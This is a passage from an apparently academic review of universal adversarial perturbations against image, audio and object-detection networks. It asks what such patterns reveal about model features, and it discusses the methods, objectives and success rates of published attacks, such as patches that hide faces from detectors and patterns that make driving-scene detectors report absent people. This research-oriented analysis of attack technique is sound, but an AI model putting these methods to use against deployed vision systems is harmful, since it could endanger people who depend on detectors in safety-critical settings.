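As K grows, the patterns look more like birds and accuracy falls, but these changes happen mostly over different ranges of K. Most of the information is gone by K = 32, whereas the bird shapes become obvious only at about 64. Between 32 and 256, the birds become much clearer while accuracy drops by less than three points. So the appearance of the shapes is not what causes the loss of information. A visible bird also adds nothing that a new network can use, or at least nothing that this test can detect.

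Park and colleagues conclude that a pattern computed over several images is a different kind of thing from a weakened image-specific one, possibly because it has to interact with different non-robust features in each photograph. They tested whether the images simply share the budget, in which case two images with a joint budget of 6 would be like one image with a budget of 3. The single image gave 76.6 per cent, and the two images gave 57.1 per cent.

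Choosing similar images does not help much either. Accuracy was 23.9 per cent with patterns computed only on photographs from a single class, such as dogs, and 27.1 per cent with patterns from a single sub-class, such as terriers. Even patterns computed over many altered copies of one photograph showed similar, though fainter, shapes.

One plausible explanation is that many of the cues that help classify real photographs work only in context. A slight change of texture may raise the "bird" score on a patch of sky but not on a tabletop. Averaging removes such cues and keeps the few that raise the score almost anywhere. Those few are best able to override the content of a photograph, but they needn't be the most useful for classifying real photographs. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for both the lost accuracy and why the patterns work so widely.

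### Robust feature leakage

The accuracy is only 23 per cent, and some of it might come from robust features that the perturbations changed slightly. In that case, the non-robust content would be even smaller.

In the linear example, x₁ starts out unrelated to the randomly assigned label. But the perturbation adds 0.6 to x₁ when that label is "bird" and subtracts 0.6 when it isn't, so the two become slightly correlated. A new classifier that learns this correlation will classify real images correctly using x₁, even though x₁ is a robust feature that no perturbation of this size could reverse.

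Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a simple linear classifier trained to be robust, and trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed images using only those ten. It reached 23.5 per cent on real images. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could have picked up more. (Goh sets it against a total of 88 per cent, but the CIFAR-10 figure reported by Ilyas and colleagues is 63.3.)

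Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had foreseen this problem and built a second dataset to address it. Its new labels follow a fixed rule, so every car, for example, is labelled "bird". Robust features such as wheels now point to the wrong class, because every image labelled "bird" shows a car. A network that relied on these features would do worse than chance on real images, as Goh's ten features did, with 6.81 per cent accuracy. New networks trained on this dataset still reached 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet. Crawford and colleagues got a lower 33.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is still more than three times chance.

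Park and colleagues applied the same safeguard to universal patterns with a limit of 8 per pixel value. Accuracy fell from 26.5 per cent with random labels to 19.1 per cent with the fixed rule. The second figure is probably the best evidence that the patterns contain some non-robust class information, because everything visible in the training images would have led the network to wrong answers.

They also adapted Goh's method. They froze the features of networks already trained on real images and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the random-label images with universal patterns.

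| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, different starting point | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs but can't explain everything, because ordinary features capture more of the signal than robust ones. That seems right, but 22.3 per cent is not far below the 26.5 per cent that a network trained from scratch achieves, so leakage could explain a good part of the headline figure.

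A third check gives clearer evidence against leakage. The team multiplied the ordinary network's universal "bird" pattern by larger and larger factors. That network reported birds more and more often, as did a second ordinary network trained independently, but an adversarially trained network did not react at any strength. Such patterns can affect the adversarially trained network, since one computed for it with a norm of 30 did work. That pattern also worked on the ordinary network, even when scaled down. If the ordinary network's pattern were made mainly of robust features, strengthening it should eventually have affected the adversarially trained network.

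The apparent disagreement between the second and third checks may arise because a linear classifier trained for the purpose can detect traces that are much too weak to change a network's prediction. The third check is also narrower, since the reported example concerns one target class.

When the pattern is magnified, people can see a bird's head in it, yet the robust network, which classifies about 87 per cent of real images correctly, does not respond to the pattern. Park and colleagues infer that people can sometimes recognise non-robust features, and that ordinary networks may depend partly on cues that are faint but meaningful to people, such as the hint of a head. A familiar shape in a pattern therefore does not show that the network uses the robust, visible version of that shape.

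### Whether other networks respond

A perturbation that uses features common to several networks should affect all of them, so transfer between networks gives a second estimate of shared content. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this among five network designs, where those that learned most from the perturbed images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

Park and colleagues computed universal and image-specific perturbations on a ResNet-18, then tested them on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG16. They included only images on which the perturbation had succeeded against the first network, and counted a transfer as successful only if the new network predicted the target class. Image-specific perturbations transferred better for every class, consistent with the retraining results.

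*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) states the opposite as an established observation, that universal perturbations transfer better than image-specific ones. The two claims may disagree because they measure success differently. Universal patterns could well be better at causing errors in general but worse at producing a particular label, as Zhang's sea-lion pattern for AlexNet was. Only their ability to produce a particular label matters for this section.

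Crawford and colleagues have since refined the measurement for image-specific perturbations. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting points, average their outputs, and measure how far the average moves when the perturbation is added. They then divide this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation moves the average about as far as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 means that it hardly moves the average at all. On CIFAR-10, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 3, but only 0.2 per cent did when it could change by up to 8. The larger limit is similar to that of most universal patterns, and at that limit image-specific attacks on an ordinary network nearly always change something that the other networks also respond to.

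They also found that ordinary attacks survive the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these, 95.1 per cent of the perturbed images kept the target label. Of the images with perturbations built not to transfer, 3.9 per cent kept it and 85.7 per cent went back to their original class. (This doesn't contradict Park's finding about shifts, because here the image and its perturbation moved together.)

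Nobody seems to have made either measurement for universal patterns, or repeated Park's retraining comparison since it appeared in 2021. The finding that universal patterns carry less information than image-specific ones holds across two datasets and two kinds of budget, but it comes from a single paper that tested small networks with ten classes.

### What each view can claim

The squares and the 19.1 per cent are some evidence for the view of Jetley and colleagues that a network classifies with the same directions that make it vulnerable. The parts that look like a bird produce most of the effect, and a new network can learn something true about birds from the pattern as a whole. This also gives a reason to think that the network relies on such properties, since a property that occurs in real birds and raises the network's bird score must add something to the score of real birds. The input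 x₂ in the opening example adds nothing, because it never varies in real images.

A feature can carry information about the class and still contribute little to the score, as a small change to the example shows. Let x₂ be 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for everything else, so that x₂ alone would classify every real image correctly. A real bird now scores 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, and x₂ supplies 13 per cent of that. The same perturbation still adds 2.4, moves every non-bird from −2.3 to 0.1, and gets three quarters of its effect through x₂. An analyst who judged from the perturbation would be right that the classifier uses x₂, but would overestimate its share of the score on real images almost sixfold. Setting x₂ to zero would not change the label of any real image. Weight decay does not solve the problem either, since keeping some weight on x₂ now helps the classifier fit the training data.

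The results count against Zhao and colleagues' claim that universal patterns lie in regions the network has not learned, because arbitrary regions should give about 10 per cent in the retraining test, or less with the fixed rule. The patterns may still work mostly through weak points and contain a little class information as well. The retraining test can't exclude this milder version of the claim, because it detects whether information is present, not whether that information produced the label. Park and colleagues did not retrain separately on the most and least recognisable squares, which would have connected the two findings. Li and colleagues' objection that such features may be shortcuts useful only for training with labels also applies to universal patterns, because all of Park and colleagues' new networks were trained that way.

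For anyone who treats the patterns as hypotheses, the squares are more useful than the accuracy figures. An average over ten classes doesn't identify any feature, but if a small square shows a bird's head and produces the label "bird", researchers can cover the heads in photographs of real birds and count how many the network still recognises. Park and colleagues measured what their patterns add to images and what new networks learn from them, but they didn't test the effect of removing features from photographs of real birds.

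## Whether a class has one pattern or many

A small square showing a bird's head may be enough to make a network output the label "bird", but a patch of feathers might work just as well. If several unlike patterns produce the same label, finding one shows that it is sufficient to change the model's output, but not that it is necessary.

Another classifier with two inputs illustrates the difference. Its score is

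s = max(x₁, x₂) − 1

and it answers "bird" when s is positive. In real images, both inputs are 2 for a bird and 0 for anything else. An attacker with a 2-norm budget of 1.5 can turn every non-bird into a bird with the perturbation (1.5, 0), and equally well with (0, 1.5). Only the larger input affects the maximum, so a search that starts with x₁ slightly ahead will keep raising x₁ and never try x₂. An analyst who saw only the resulting pattern would expect the classifier to fail on birds without x₁. But a real bird with x₁ set to 0 still scores 1, because x₂ is still 2. The classifier fails only when both inputs are missing.

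Repeating the search from other starting points would reveal the second pattern. It would not help with the linear classifier s = x₁ + 3·x₂ from the previous section, which has a single best perturbation when each input has its own limit. Every run would return that perturbation and overstate the importance of x₂. Getting the same pattern from every run is therefore only weak evidence that the model relies on what the pattern shows, though getting different patterns is a good reason not to treat any one of them as the model's template for a class.

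### Two objectives for one face detector

The clearest real example is *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which uses visible patches instead of faint changes to the whole picture. The same patch goes on every face, usually on the forehead, and is scaled to about half the face's width. It is a suppressing perturbation, meant to make a detector miss objects that are present.

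The detector scores a dense grid of preset boxes, called anchors, and reports a face wherever the score exceeds 0.99. The team's original objective is to maximise

−(1/N) Σ log Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the detector's confidence that box i contains a face. The sum runs over the N boxes whose overlap with a real face, measured by IoU, is above 0.6. The expression grows as those scores fall. A box drawn tightly around the patch covers only about a quarter of the face's box, so its IoU is about 0.25 and the objective ignores it. Nothing in the formula rewards or penalises a patch that the detector mistakes for a face.

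The patches nevertheless came to look like faces, whether the search started from random noise, photographs of objects such as a parachute or a lemon, or photographs of faces. The detector reported the finished patches as faces, so they also worked as fabricating perturbations, which make a detector report objects that are absent. Yang and colleagues saw the same resemblance with other patch sizes and positions, deeper networks, three other detector designs and each half of the training photographs. They judged the resemblance by eye, but the detector's false reports support their judgment.

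The revised objective, Patch-Combination, keeps the formula but changes which boxes it counts. A box enters the sum if it scores above 0.5 and has an IoU above 0.3 with either a real face or the patch. As soon as the patch begins to resemble a face, the box around it scores highly and enters the sum, and the optimization then lowers its score. The resulting patches don't look like faces to the researchers, and the detector doesn't classify them as faces.

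The table gives results for the easiest of the three groups of photographs in WIDER FACE, the collection they used.

| Patch on each face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise, not optimised | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Photographs of four objects, not optimised | 98.9–99.1% | 51.8–55.2% |
| Photographs of three faces, not optimised | 51.8–98.4% | 30.2–39.5% |
| Original objective, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
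| Original objective, starting from a banana | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Revised objective | 98.2% | 20.6% |

The recall figures don't support Yang and colleagues' description of the patches without faces as "equally successful". Any patch hides part of the face, so the fairest baseline is the 54.9 per cent recall with unoptimised noise. The face-like patch that started from noise removed 95 per cent of the detections left at that baseline, and the revised patch removed 62 per cent. The description makes more sense by the team's own criterion, which counts an attack as a failure if the detector reports a face on the patch. An attacker who wants no boxes at all would prefer the revised patch.

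The face-like appearance survived many changes of starting image and detector, so it must come from something these detectors have in common after training on faces, combined with the objective. The cause may be how the detector learns to reject boxes. During training, an anchor counts as background if its IoU with a real face is below 0.4. A large box with only a small face inside it is therefore an example of background, and the detector may learn to treat a small face as evidence against the large box around it. A face-like patch on a real face would then count against the box around that face. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for a result they play down, which is that ordinary photographs of faces lowered recall much further than noise or objects did. Patches computed for two other detector designs left recall at about 29 and 30 per cent on this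 one, no better than the most effective of those photographs.

If this explanation is right, the face in the patch shows how the detector rejects boxes of the wrong size, not which features it uses to accept a real face. The photographs were also far less effective than the optimised patches, so much of the suppression must depend on details that ordinary faces lack.

The revised patches make a detector miss most faces without adding anything face-like, so strong suppression doesn't require a face-like pattern. The near-total suppression achieved with the original objective may still require one. This comparison isn't enough to tell, because the revised search had to meet an extra condition, which might have weakened any patch.

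Someone who thinks the patterns are real features could object that two patches may look different to people and still affect the same features inside the network. The low score of the revised patch's own box shows only that the detector does not take the patch for a complete face. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the internal features each patch activates. Sun and colleagues made a coarser measurement on classifiers. They found that targeted patterns lower the entropy of a network's layers, which they interpret as the network becoming certain of its answer earlier than usual. But two patterns could lower a layer's entropy equally through quite different features.

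The unoptimised covers are better evidence of what the detector relies on than any of the optimised patches. Hiding a quarter of the face's bounding box with noise lowered recall by 18.5 points, and the four photographs of objects had much the same effect. The content of the cover therefore made little difference unless it was a face. These covers tested the effect of removing the upper face, but Yang and colleagues used them only as a control and did not try unoptimised covers elsewhere on the face.

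### One target class, different source classes

Patterns for classifiers look more uniform when the objective stays the same. Park and colleagues obtained similar "feline" patterns from different starting points, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows "sea lion" patterns for several network designs, with the animal recognizable to a person in the patterns. Changing the objective can produce a pattern for the same class that behaves differently.

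Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, set themselves the same task as Akhtar's first attack, turning one source class into one target class while leaving the other classes alone. The loss is

L = L_source + α·L_others

The first term falls as source images move to the target class, and the second falls as the other images keep their original labels. The weight α balances the two terms and is normally 1. Each pixel value may change by at most 15.

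Across four ImageNet networks and ten pairs of classes, about 75 per cent of the source images received the target label, compared with 16 per cent of the others. The gap was widest on German traffic signs. In one pair, the pattern made two networks classify every sign of the source class as the target sign, while only 1.1 and 1.6 per cent of the remaining signs received that label. Benz and colleagues suggest that the traffic signs were easier because signs of one type look so alike.

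They then dropped the second term and computed patterns from the source class alone. These patterns also moved 74.5 per cent of other images to the target class on ImageNet and 98.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) similarly reports that untargeted patterns computed against only one class still fool a network on other classes. The search evidently finds a general pattern unless the loss discourages it.

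A pattern computed only on wigs, say, also works on flagpoles, which supports the view that such a pattern is a self-contained feature of the target class. But other patterns are selective. If a pattern makes the model classify wigs as lab coats but doesn't change how it classifies most other pictures, the effect must depend on something in the photographs of wigs, and not just on a strong lab-coat feature in the pattern.

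Varying the weight α can produce a range of patterns between these two kinds. In a test on one ImageNet network, increasing α from 0.1 to 2 reduced the share of other images that moved from 60.6 to 9.0 per cent, while the share of source images that moved fell only from 98 to 90 per cent. At α = 10 the attack failed completely. Several patterns were therefore almost equally good at attacking the source class, and the researcher's choice of α determined which one the search produced.

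It is less clear whether these patterns also look different. Benz and colleagues did not compare them directly, although their ten CIFAR-10 pairs would have allowed it. Two of the pairs have "cat" as the target class (one from frogs and one from ships), two have "frog" and two have "deer".

### Why untargeted perturbations favour one class

An untargeted search tends to settle on the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed in 2016, even though it has no preferred label, so its result is a less neutral guide to the model than it might seem. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) investigated why in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using a small network that sorts short audio recordings into ten spoken commands, silence and "unknown".

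They ran an adapted version of the 2016 procedure, which shuffles the recordings into a different order each time, ten times on the same network. Then they barred the search from moving towards "left", the most frequent dominant class, and ran it ten more times. Finally, they barred "unknown" as well.

| Classes barred | Dominant class (number of runs) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | "left" (5), "unknown" (2), both together (2), "up" (1) | 37.9% |
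| "left" | "unknown" (9), "up" (1) | 34.9% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" (7), "right" (2), "go" (1) | 33.8% |

Here the same network and procedure produced different results from run to run. Excluding the two most common results lowered the success rate by only four points, so the network was nearly as vulnerable to patterns that led to other results. A single search that produced a "left" pattern would therefore have revealed little about how easily it could have produced an "up" pattern instead.

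Vadillo and colleagues tested the 2016 guess that dominant classes occupy large regions of input space by having the network classify a million random sounds. It labelled every one "silence", which was never a dominant class. This counts against the guess but doesn't settle it, because random noise is very unlike speech, and the classes could occupy quite different proportions of the space near real recordings.

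Vadillo and colleagues observed that the network assigns the perturbation by itself to the dominant class with high confidence. During the first pass of the search, that confidence rose with the success rate (average correlation 0.79). They then computed perturbations without any recordings, only maximising the network's confidence in a chosen class. When added to recordings, these changed the label 32.6 per cent of the time for "left" and 30.3 per cent for "unknown", compared with 16.9 to 25.5 per cent for the other classes. Most of the changed labels were the chosen class. They infer that a network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than to those of others, and that the classes whose features it is most sensitive to become dominant.

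Two papers on images support part of this account. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports that, for every network it tested, the most common label on perturbed images was the label the network gave the perturbation alone. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) treats the dominant label as a "pseudo-target", which the optimisation reaches although nobody chose it. An untargeted pattern can therefore be interpreted in the same way as a targeted one, with the same reservations. Sensitivity describes only how a network responds to a perturbation. "Left" was the easiest word to provoke, but that doesn't mean the network recognises real recordings of "left" by the same sounds.

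### Patterns for adversarially trained models

Dominance also depends on how the model was trained. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) trained networks on perturbed images to make them less sensitive to small perturbations. Each perturbation had to work on a whole group of training images, which made it more like a universal one. They measured robustness as the smallest change per pixel value that let them make a network misclassify 75 per cent of images.

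On 200 ImageNet classes, this change rose from 8.4 for an ordinary network to 25.6 after the new training, while accuracy fell from 77.6 to 72.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 14.9 to 44.1, with accuracy of about 90 per cent. The patterns for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network looked like fine-grained noise, while those for the more robust networks had more structure and sometimes resembled objects.

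The patterns differ in size as well as in the network they were made for, so they don't establish that robust networks use more human-like features. A budget three times as large allows shapes that a small one would cut off, and Akhtar and colleagues obtained repeated features of the target class from ordinary networks by removing the limit. Computing patterns for both kinds of network at both budgets would separate the effect of the budget from that of the network. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee smooth patterns, since its standard form, which uses a separate perturbation for each image, still led to patterns resembling high-frequency noise on ImageNet.

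Mummadi and colleagues also recorded the labels that untargeted patterns produced. The ordinary ImageNet network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, while the adversarially trained networks spread their errors over many more classes. Dominant labels are part of the case for Jetley's view, but they largely disappear in the adversarially trained networks, even though large perturbations still fool them. Mummadi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to re-examine the link between vulnerable and useful directions on defended models. Jetley's view could still be right, because a perturbation might combine directions belonging to several classes, and the predicted class might then depend on the photograph. Repeating Jetley's projection experiment on an adversarially trained network would test the view more directly than counting labels.

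Mummadi and colleagues describe another limit on every universal pattern, whatever the training. In a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, they found that an image-specific perturbation both adds structure from the target scene and weakens edges already in the picture. A universal perturbation can't weaken edges whose positions aren't known in advance, so it has to add stronger structure instead. Their robustness figures fit this. The network trained on shared perturbations withstood targeted universal patterns of up to about 112 per pixel value, against 62 after standard adversarial training, but withstood image-specific ones only up to about 6, against 11. A universal pattern can therefore show which added features change the model's output, but not which existing features would change it if removed.

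### Reporting more than one pattern

A fair assessment of a class would start with repeated runs with different starting patterns and image orders. Three runs are too few. In Vadillo's experiment, "up" was dominant in one of the ten unrestricted runs. If that is its true frequency, the chance of not seeing it is 73 per cent with three runs and 35 per cent with ten, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would take 29 runs. Where the method uses a seed image or a canvas, as Akhtar's and Zhao's do, this should vary too, because it affects what people see.

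Some methods produce the same pattern on every run. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) calculates the pattern directly from the network's weights, without training images or adjustable settings, so running it again on the same network should give the same result. That consistency comes from the method and doesn't show that a class has only one pattern. The calculated pattern fools ImageNet networks 34 to 51 per cent of the time, and others may work as well or better.

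The interpretation should also cover at least two objectives with the same purpose, such as suppressing detections with and without a penalty on detections of the pattern itself. Readers can't tell whether the resulting patterns are comparable without each one's success rate and the rate for an unoptimised pattern of the same size. For Yang's detector, patches became face-like whenever the objective ignored the box around the patch. Including that box stopped this but made the patches somewhat less effective at suppressing detections.

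For the same reason, tests should cover several perturbation budgets and several sizes of image set, since Park's bird shapes depended on the size of the set. The results should also include the share of runs in which viewers unaware of the target class named each structure. Only structure that recurs across runs, objectives and budgets should go on to a removal test.

It is also informative if no feature recurs across runs. For example, if the patterns that make a detector report pedestrians show a head and shoulders in some runs and legs in others, there is reason to suspect that the detector can use either, like the classifier that takes the larger of two inputs.

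## Whether results from image classifiers carry over to object detectors

Almost all the universal patterns discussed so far come from image classifiers. An object detector must also locate each object, which changes what a fixed pattern has to do and what its success would show. Detection also adds another reason that several different patterns could work against the same class, because a detector can miss a pedestrian for several unrelated reasons.

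### What a fixed pattern has to overcome

An ImageNet photograph usually shows one large object, and a pattern designed to make a classifier output "bird" only has to raise that class's score above all the others. Detectors work differently, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. A common type covers the picture with anchors, which are preset boxes of many shapes and sizes. For each box, it estimates whether there is an object inside, which class the object belongs to and how to correct the box's edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLOv4 do all this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first use a region proposal network to find regions that may contain an object of any class, then classify and refine those regions with a second network. Most detectors then remove duplicates by non-maximum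 suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box for a class and discards others of that class that overlap it too much.

This makes suppression harder than fabrication. Suppose 20 candidate boxes fit a pedestrian well. If a perturbation lowers only the best box's score, the detector reports the next best box instead, so erasing the pedestrian means pushing all 20 scores below the confidence threshold. A perturbation that succeeded with each box 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would erase the pedestrian only 12 per cent of the time. One that raised each of 20 empty boxes above the threshold 10 per cent of the time, again independently, would produce at least one false pedestrian 88 per cent of the time. Real outcomes are far from independent because neighbouring boxes share most of their pixels, but suppression still has to work on every box, while fabrication needs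 only one.

A pattern that covers the whole image is fixed, but pedestrians appear in different places, so each one overlaps a different part of it. Pedestrians also differ in size, so a shape 64 pixels tall in the pattern could cover a distant pedestrian from head to foot but only an eighth of the height of one who is 512 pixels tall. A suppressing pattern therefore probably needs structure that repeats across the frame and works at several sizes, whereas a fabricating pattern can rely on one shape in one place. If a suppressing pattern looks like texture, this may reflect the task more than the features the detector uses.

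*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) gives some evidence about position, although it uses visible patches. Patches trained in more varied positions remained more effective when moved. With random placement, the success rate was 56.1 per cent, whereas in the most favourable experiments the patch suppressed every detection in most cases. The success rate is measured against a plain white patch, so it doesn't count objects that the detector missed only because a patch covered them.

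### Several ways to miss a pedestrian

Many detectors have a "background" option, which ImageNet classifiers lack. Suppose a detector converts two raw scores for a box, z_p for "pedestrian" and z_b for "background", into a confidence:

P(pedestrian) = e^(z_p) / (e^(z_p) + e^(z_b))

With z_p = 4 and z_b = 1, the confidence is 0.95. One perturbation lowers z_p to 0, and another raises z_b to 5 without changing z_p. Each reduces the confidence to 0.27. The first has weakened the evidence for a pedestrian, while the second may have added something that looks like a wall. In a two-stage detector, a third perturbation could stop the region proposal network from selecting the region, so the second network never scores the pedestrian.

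A universal pattern can't easily weaken the evidence for a pedestrian because, as Mummadi and colleagues pointed out, it can't erase existing edges. It has to add structure that counts against a pedestrian, and such structure is hard to distinguish from evidence for something else.

Published attacks target different parts of this process. *G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) attacks the region proposal network with a universal perturbation that lowers its foreground confidence and raises its background confidence. *Suppress with a Patch* uses a patch to lower objectness, the detector's estimate that a box contains any object, and its method needs no class labels. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) computes one pattern for a whole category that disrupts the region proposals, classification and box positions together. Nguyen and colleagues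 also list a universal perturbation designed only to slow a detector down by creating so many false boxes that removing duplicates takes longer.

A pattern from any of these attacks could reveal something about the detector, but only the classification part of Huang's objective directly concerns what distinguishes one class from another. The choice of objective can also determine what the pattern looks like, as Yang's face patches showed. To interpret a suppressing pattern, a researcher would need to record whether a proposal still covered each missed pedestrian and how the raw pedestrian and background scores changed. The usual measures, average precision and success rate, don't separate these cases.

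### Universal Dense Object Suppression

The detector counterpart of the 2016 procedure is Universal Dense Object Suppression, or U-DOS. Li, Zhang and Huang (2021) describe it in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, an article in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. The aim is to find one faint pattern that stops a detector from finding any object in most images. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a slightly simplified version to compare how easily a detector loses different kinds of road object. Their search works as follows:

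1. Start with a universal pattern v and take an image I from the training set.
2. Look for an additional change u, starting from zero, that minimises Σ P_obj(r | I + v + u) + ‖v + u‖. The sum runs over all the detections r in the perturbed image, and P_obj is the probability of each detection's most likely object class. The second term favours small perturbations.
3. Use u to update v, while keeping every pixel change within the budget, which Teli and Oh set at 10.
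4. Move on to the next image and continue through the set.

The original objective also raised the probability of background. Teli and Oh removed this term because some detectors do not compute such a probability. But in Faster R-CNN, the detector they attacked, the class probabilities, including background, add up to one. Lowering the probability of every object class therefore still raises that of background, so removing the term doesn't settle whether the pattern works by hiding people or by imitating walls.

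Li, Zhang and Huang measure success with two "blind degrees". For N images and a confidence threshold θ, these are:

- image-level blind degree = (number of images with at least one detection above θ) / N
- instance-level blind degree = (total number of detections above θ) / N

Despite the name, a lower blind degree means the detector is more blind. Suppose a detector finds 6, 4, 1 and 1 objects in four images. Its image-level blind degree is 1 and its instance-level blind degree is 3. A pattern that leaves 0, 0, 1 and 1 detections lowers both to 0.5. A pattern that leaves one detection in every image removes 8 of the 12 detections, but the image-level blind degree stays at 1.

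Neither measure depends on whether the remaining detections are correct. If a pattern made the detector report every pedestrian as a dog with high confidence, both blind degrees would stay the same. They also depend on the confidence threshold. Teli and Oh used 0.7, so an object whose confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as lost, just like one whose confidence falls to zero. The blind degrees are therefore better suited to measuring whether an attack works than to identifying which features it affects.

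Li, Zhang and Huang also found that their patterns transferred between detectors with different backbones (the image-processing networks on which detectors are built) and between detector designs. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* reports that universal perturbations transfer across tasks as well as across models and datasets. So the ability to disrupt a model carries over fairly well.

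This is weak evidence that the models share features of a particular class, because any disturbance that lowers confidence enough counts as a success. Similarly, the AlexNet sea-lion pattern disrupted other classifiers but rarely made them predict "sea lion". A pattern that made several detectors report the same absent object would be better evidence that they share such features.

U-DOS also has a class-specific variant, which removes the detections of one class and leaves the others. A pattern that made the whole scene look like background, or disabled all region proposals, would remove detections of cars as well as people, so the class-specific pattern must interact with something that distinguishes the chosen class. This could be as simple as the tall, narrow boxes that fit most pedestrians, and the pattern might still work by adding evidence against people. Measuring lost detections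 separately for standing and seated people would help test whether box shape is the explanation.

### Making a detector report an absent object

Targeted attacks on detectors usually change the label of an object that is already there. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, instead make a detector report a chosen object even in an empty scene. They take a "guided image", a photograph containing the target object, and look for a perturbation that makes the detector's internal features for any other picture resemble those of the photograph. The loss is

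L = (1/HW) Σᵢ | cᵢ · sᵢ · (aᵢ − gᵢ) |²

Here aᵢ is the i-th feature map of the perturbed image, gᵢ is the same map for the guided image, and H and W are the height and width of the maps. The weight cᵢ measures how much the map as a whole contributes to the target class. It is the average gradient of the class's confidence with respect to the map, set to zero if negative. The weight sᵢ varies across the map and is large where the guided image strongly activates it. Together, these weights focus the search on the object and mostly exclude its surroundings.

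To make the pattern universal, the team updated it on one image after another while keeping the guided image fixed. They used 1,000 images from COCO, with eight target classes, and 1,000 from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, with six. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 16. They tested the patterns on 200 new images from each collection. For comparison, they adapted two earlier attacks, TOG and CAA, to directly raise the detector's final scores for the target. The table gives average success rates.

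| Images and detector | One pattern per image, guided | Universal, guided, new images | Universal, TOG, new images | Universal, CAA, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 42.1% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 0.9% | 26.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 90.5% | 89.3% | 68.9% | 75.6% |
| BDD100K, YOLOv5 | 98.3% | 97.4% | 1.1% | 28.2% |

On BDD100K, the "person" patterns worked on 99.1 per cent of the new images for Faster R-CNN and on all of them for YOLOv5. The team attributes the higher rates on BDD100K's driving scenes to how similar the scenes are. BDD100K also has only 10 classes, compared with 80 for COCO, so there are fewer alternatives to the target label.

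TOG's failure on YOLOv5 shows that the classifier method doesn't automatically carry over to detectors. Raising the target's final score is the closest equivalent to a targeted universal perturbation on a classifier, but it almost never worked on this detector. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the objectness gradient conflicts with the class gradient because YOLOv5 computes objectness and class in the same layer.

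In three of the four rows, the guided method works about as well with a universal pattern as with a separate pattern for each image. This is unusual, because a single pattern that works on many images is normally harder to find. The likely reason is that every image has the same target, the internal features of one photograph. Averaging over many images therefore can't remove details peculiar to that photograph.

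When the team magnified the universal patterns for "bird", "cat", "person" and "rider", they could recognise the general outlines of the objects, and they concluded that the method had found the critical features of these classes. But the loss rewards a pattern for reproducing a photograph's features in their original places, so an outline could come from the photograph even if the detector hardly uses that outline. Akhtar and colleagues could argue that their computation had used no images of the target class, but that argument doesn't apply to the guided patterns.

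The team's ablation gives another reason for caution, because selecting the features relevant to the class made little difference for YOLOv5. With a budget of 8, copying all the feature maps of the guided image without weighting fooled this detector in 90.9 per cent of cases, compared with 96.1 per cent with both weights. Selection mattered more for Faster R-CNN, where the rate rose from 26.3 to 42.1 per cent at the full budget. Success rates for "dog" on Faster R-CNN also varied with the choice of photograph, from 50.4 to 58.7 per cent.

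Researchers could separate the photograph's contribution from the detector's by computing "person" patterns from photographs of people in very different poses. If each outline followed the pose in its photograph, it would be a copy of the person shown there. If the same head and shoulders appeared whatever the pose, this would suggest that the detector gives them special weight. Researchers would still need to hide these features on real pedestrians to test whether the detector relies on them.

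### How researchers first inverted detector features

Researchers were visualising what detectors compute before universal perturbations were introduced. Before neural networks became standard, many detectors used HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each small part of a picture. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) reconstructed pictures that match a given set of HOG features.

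One detector reported a car in a patch of sea. Nothing in the photograph resembled a car, but a picture reconstructed from the photograph's HOG features showed something that looked like one. Reconstructions of other confident false alarms for people, chairs and cars also resembled the reported objects. Vondrick and colleagues infer that HOG itself caused these errors, and that more training data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them. This is an early precedent for the view that a detector's mistake can reflect features it uses, even if people can't see them in the original image.

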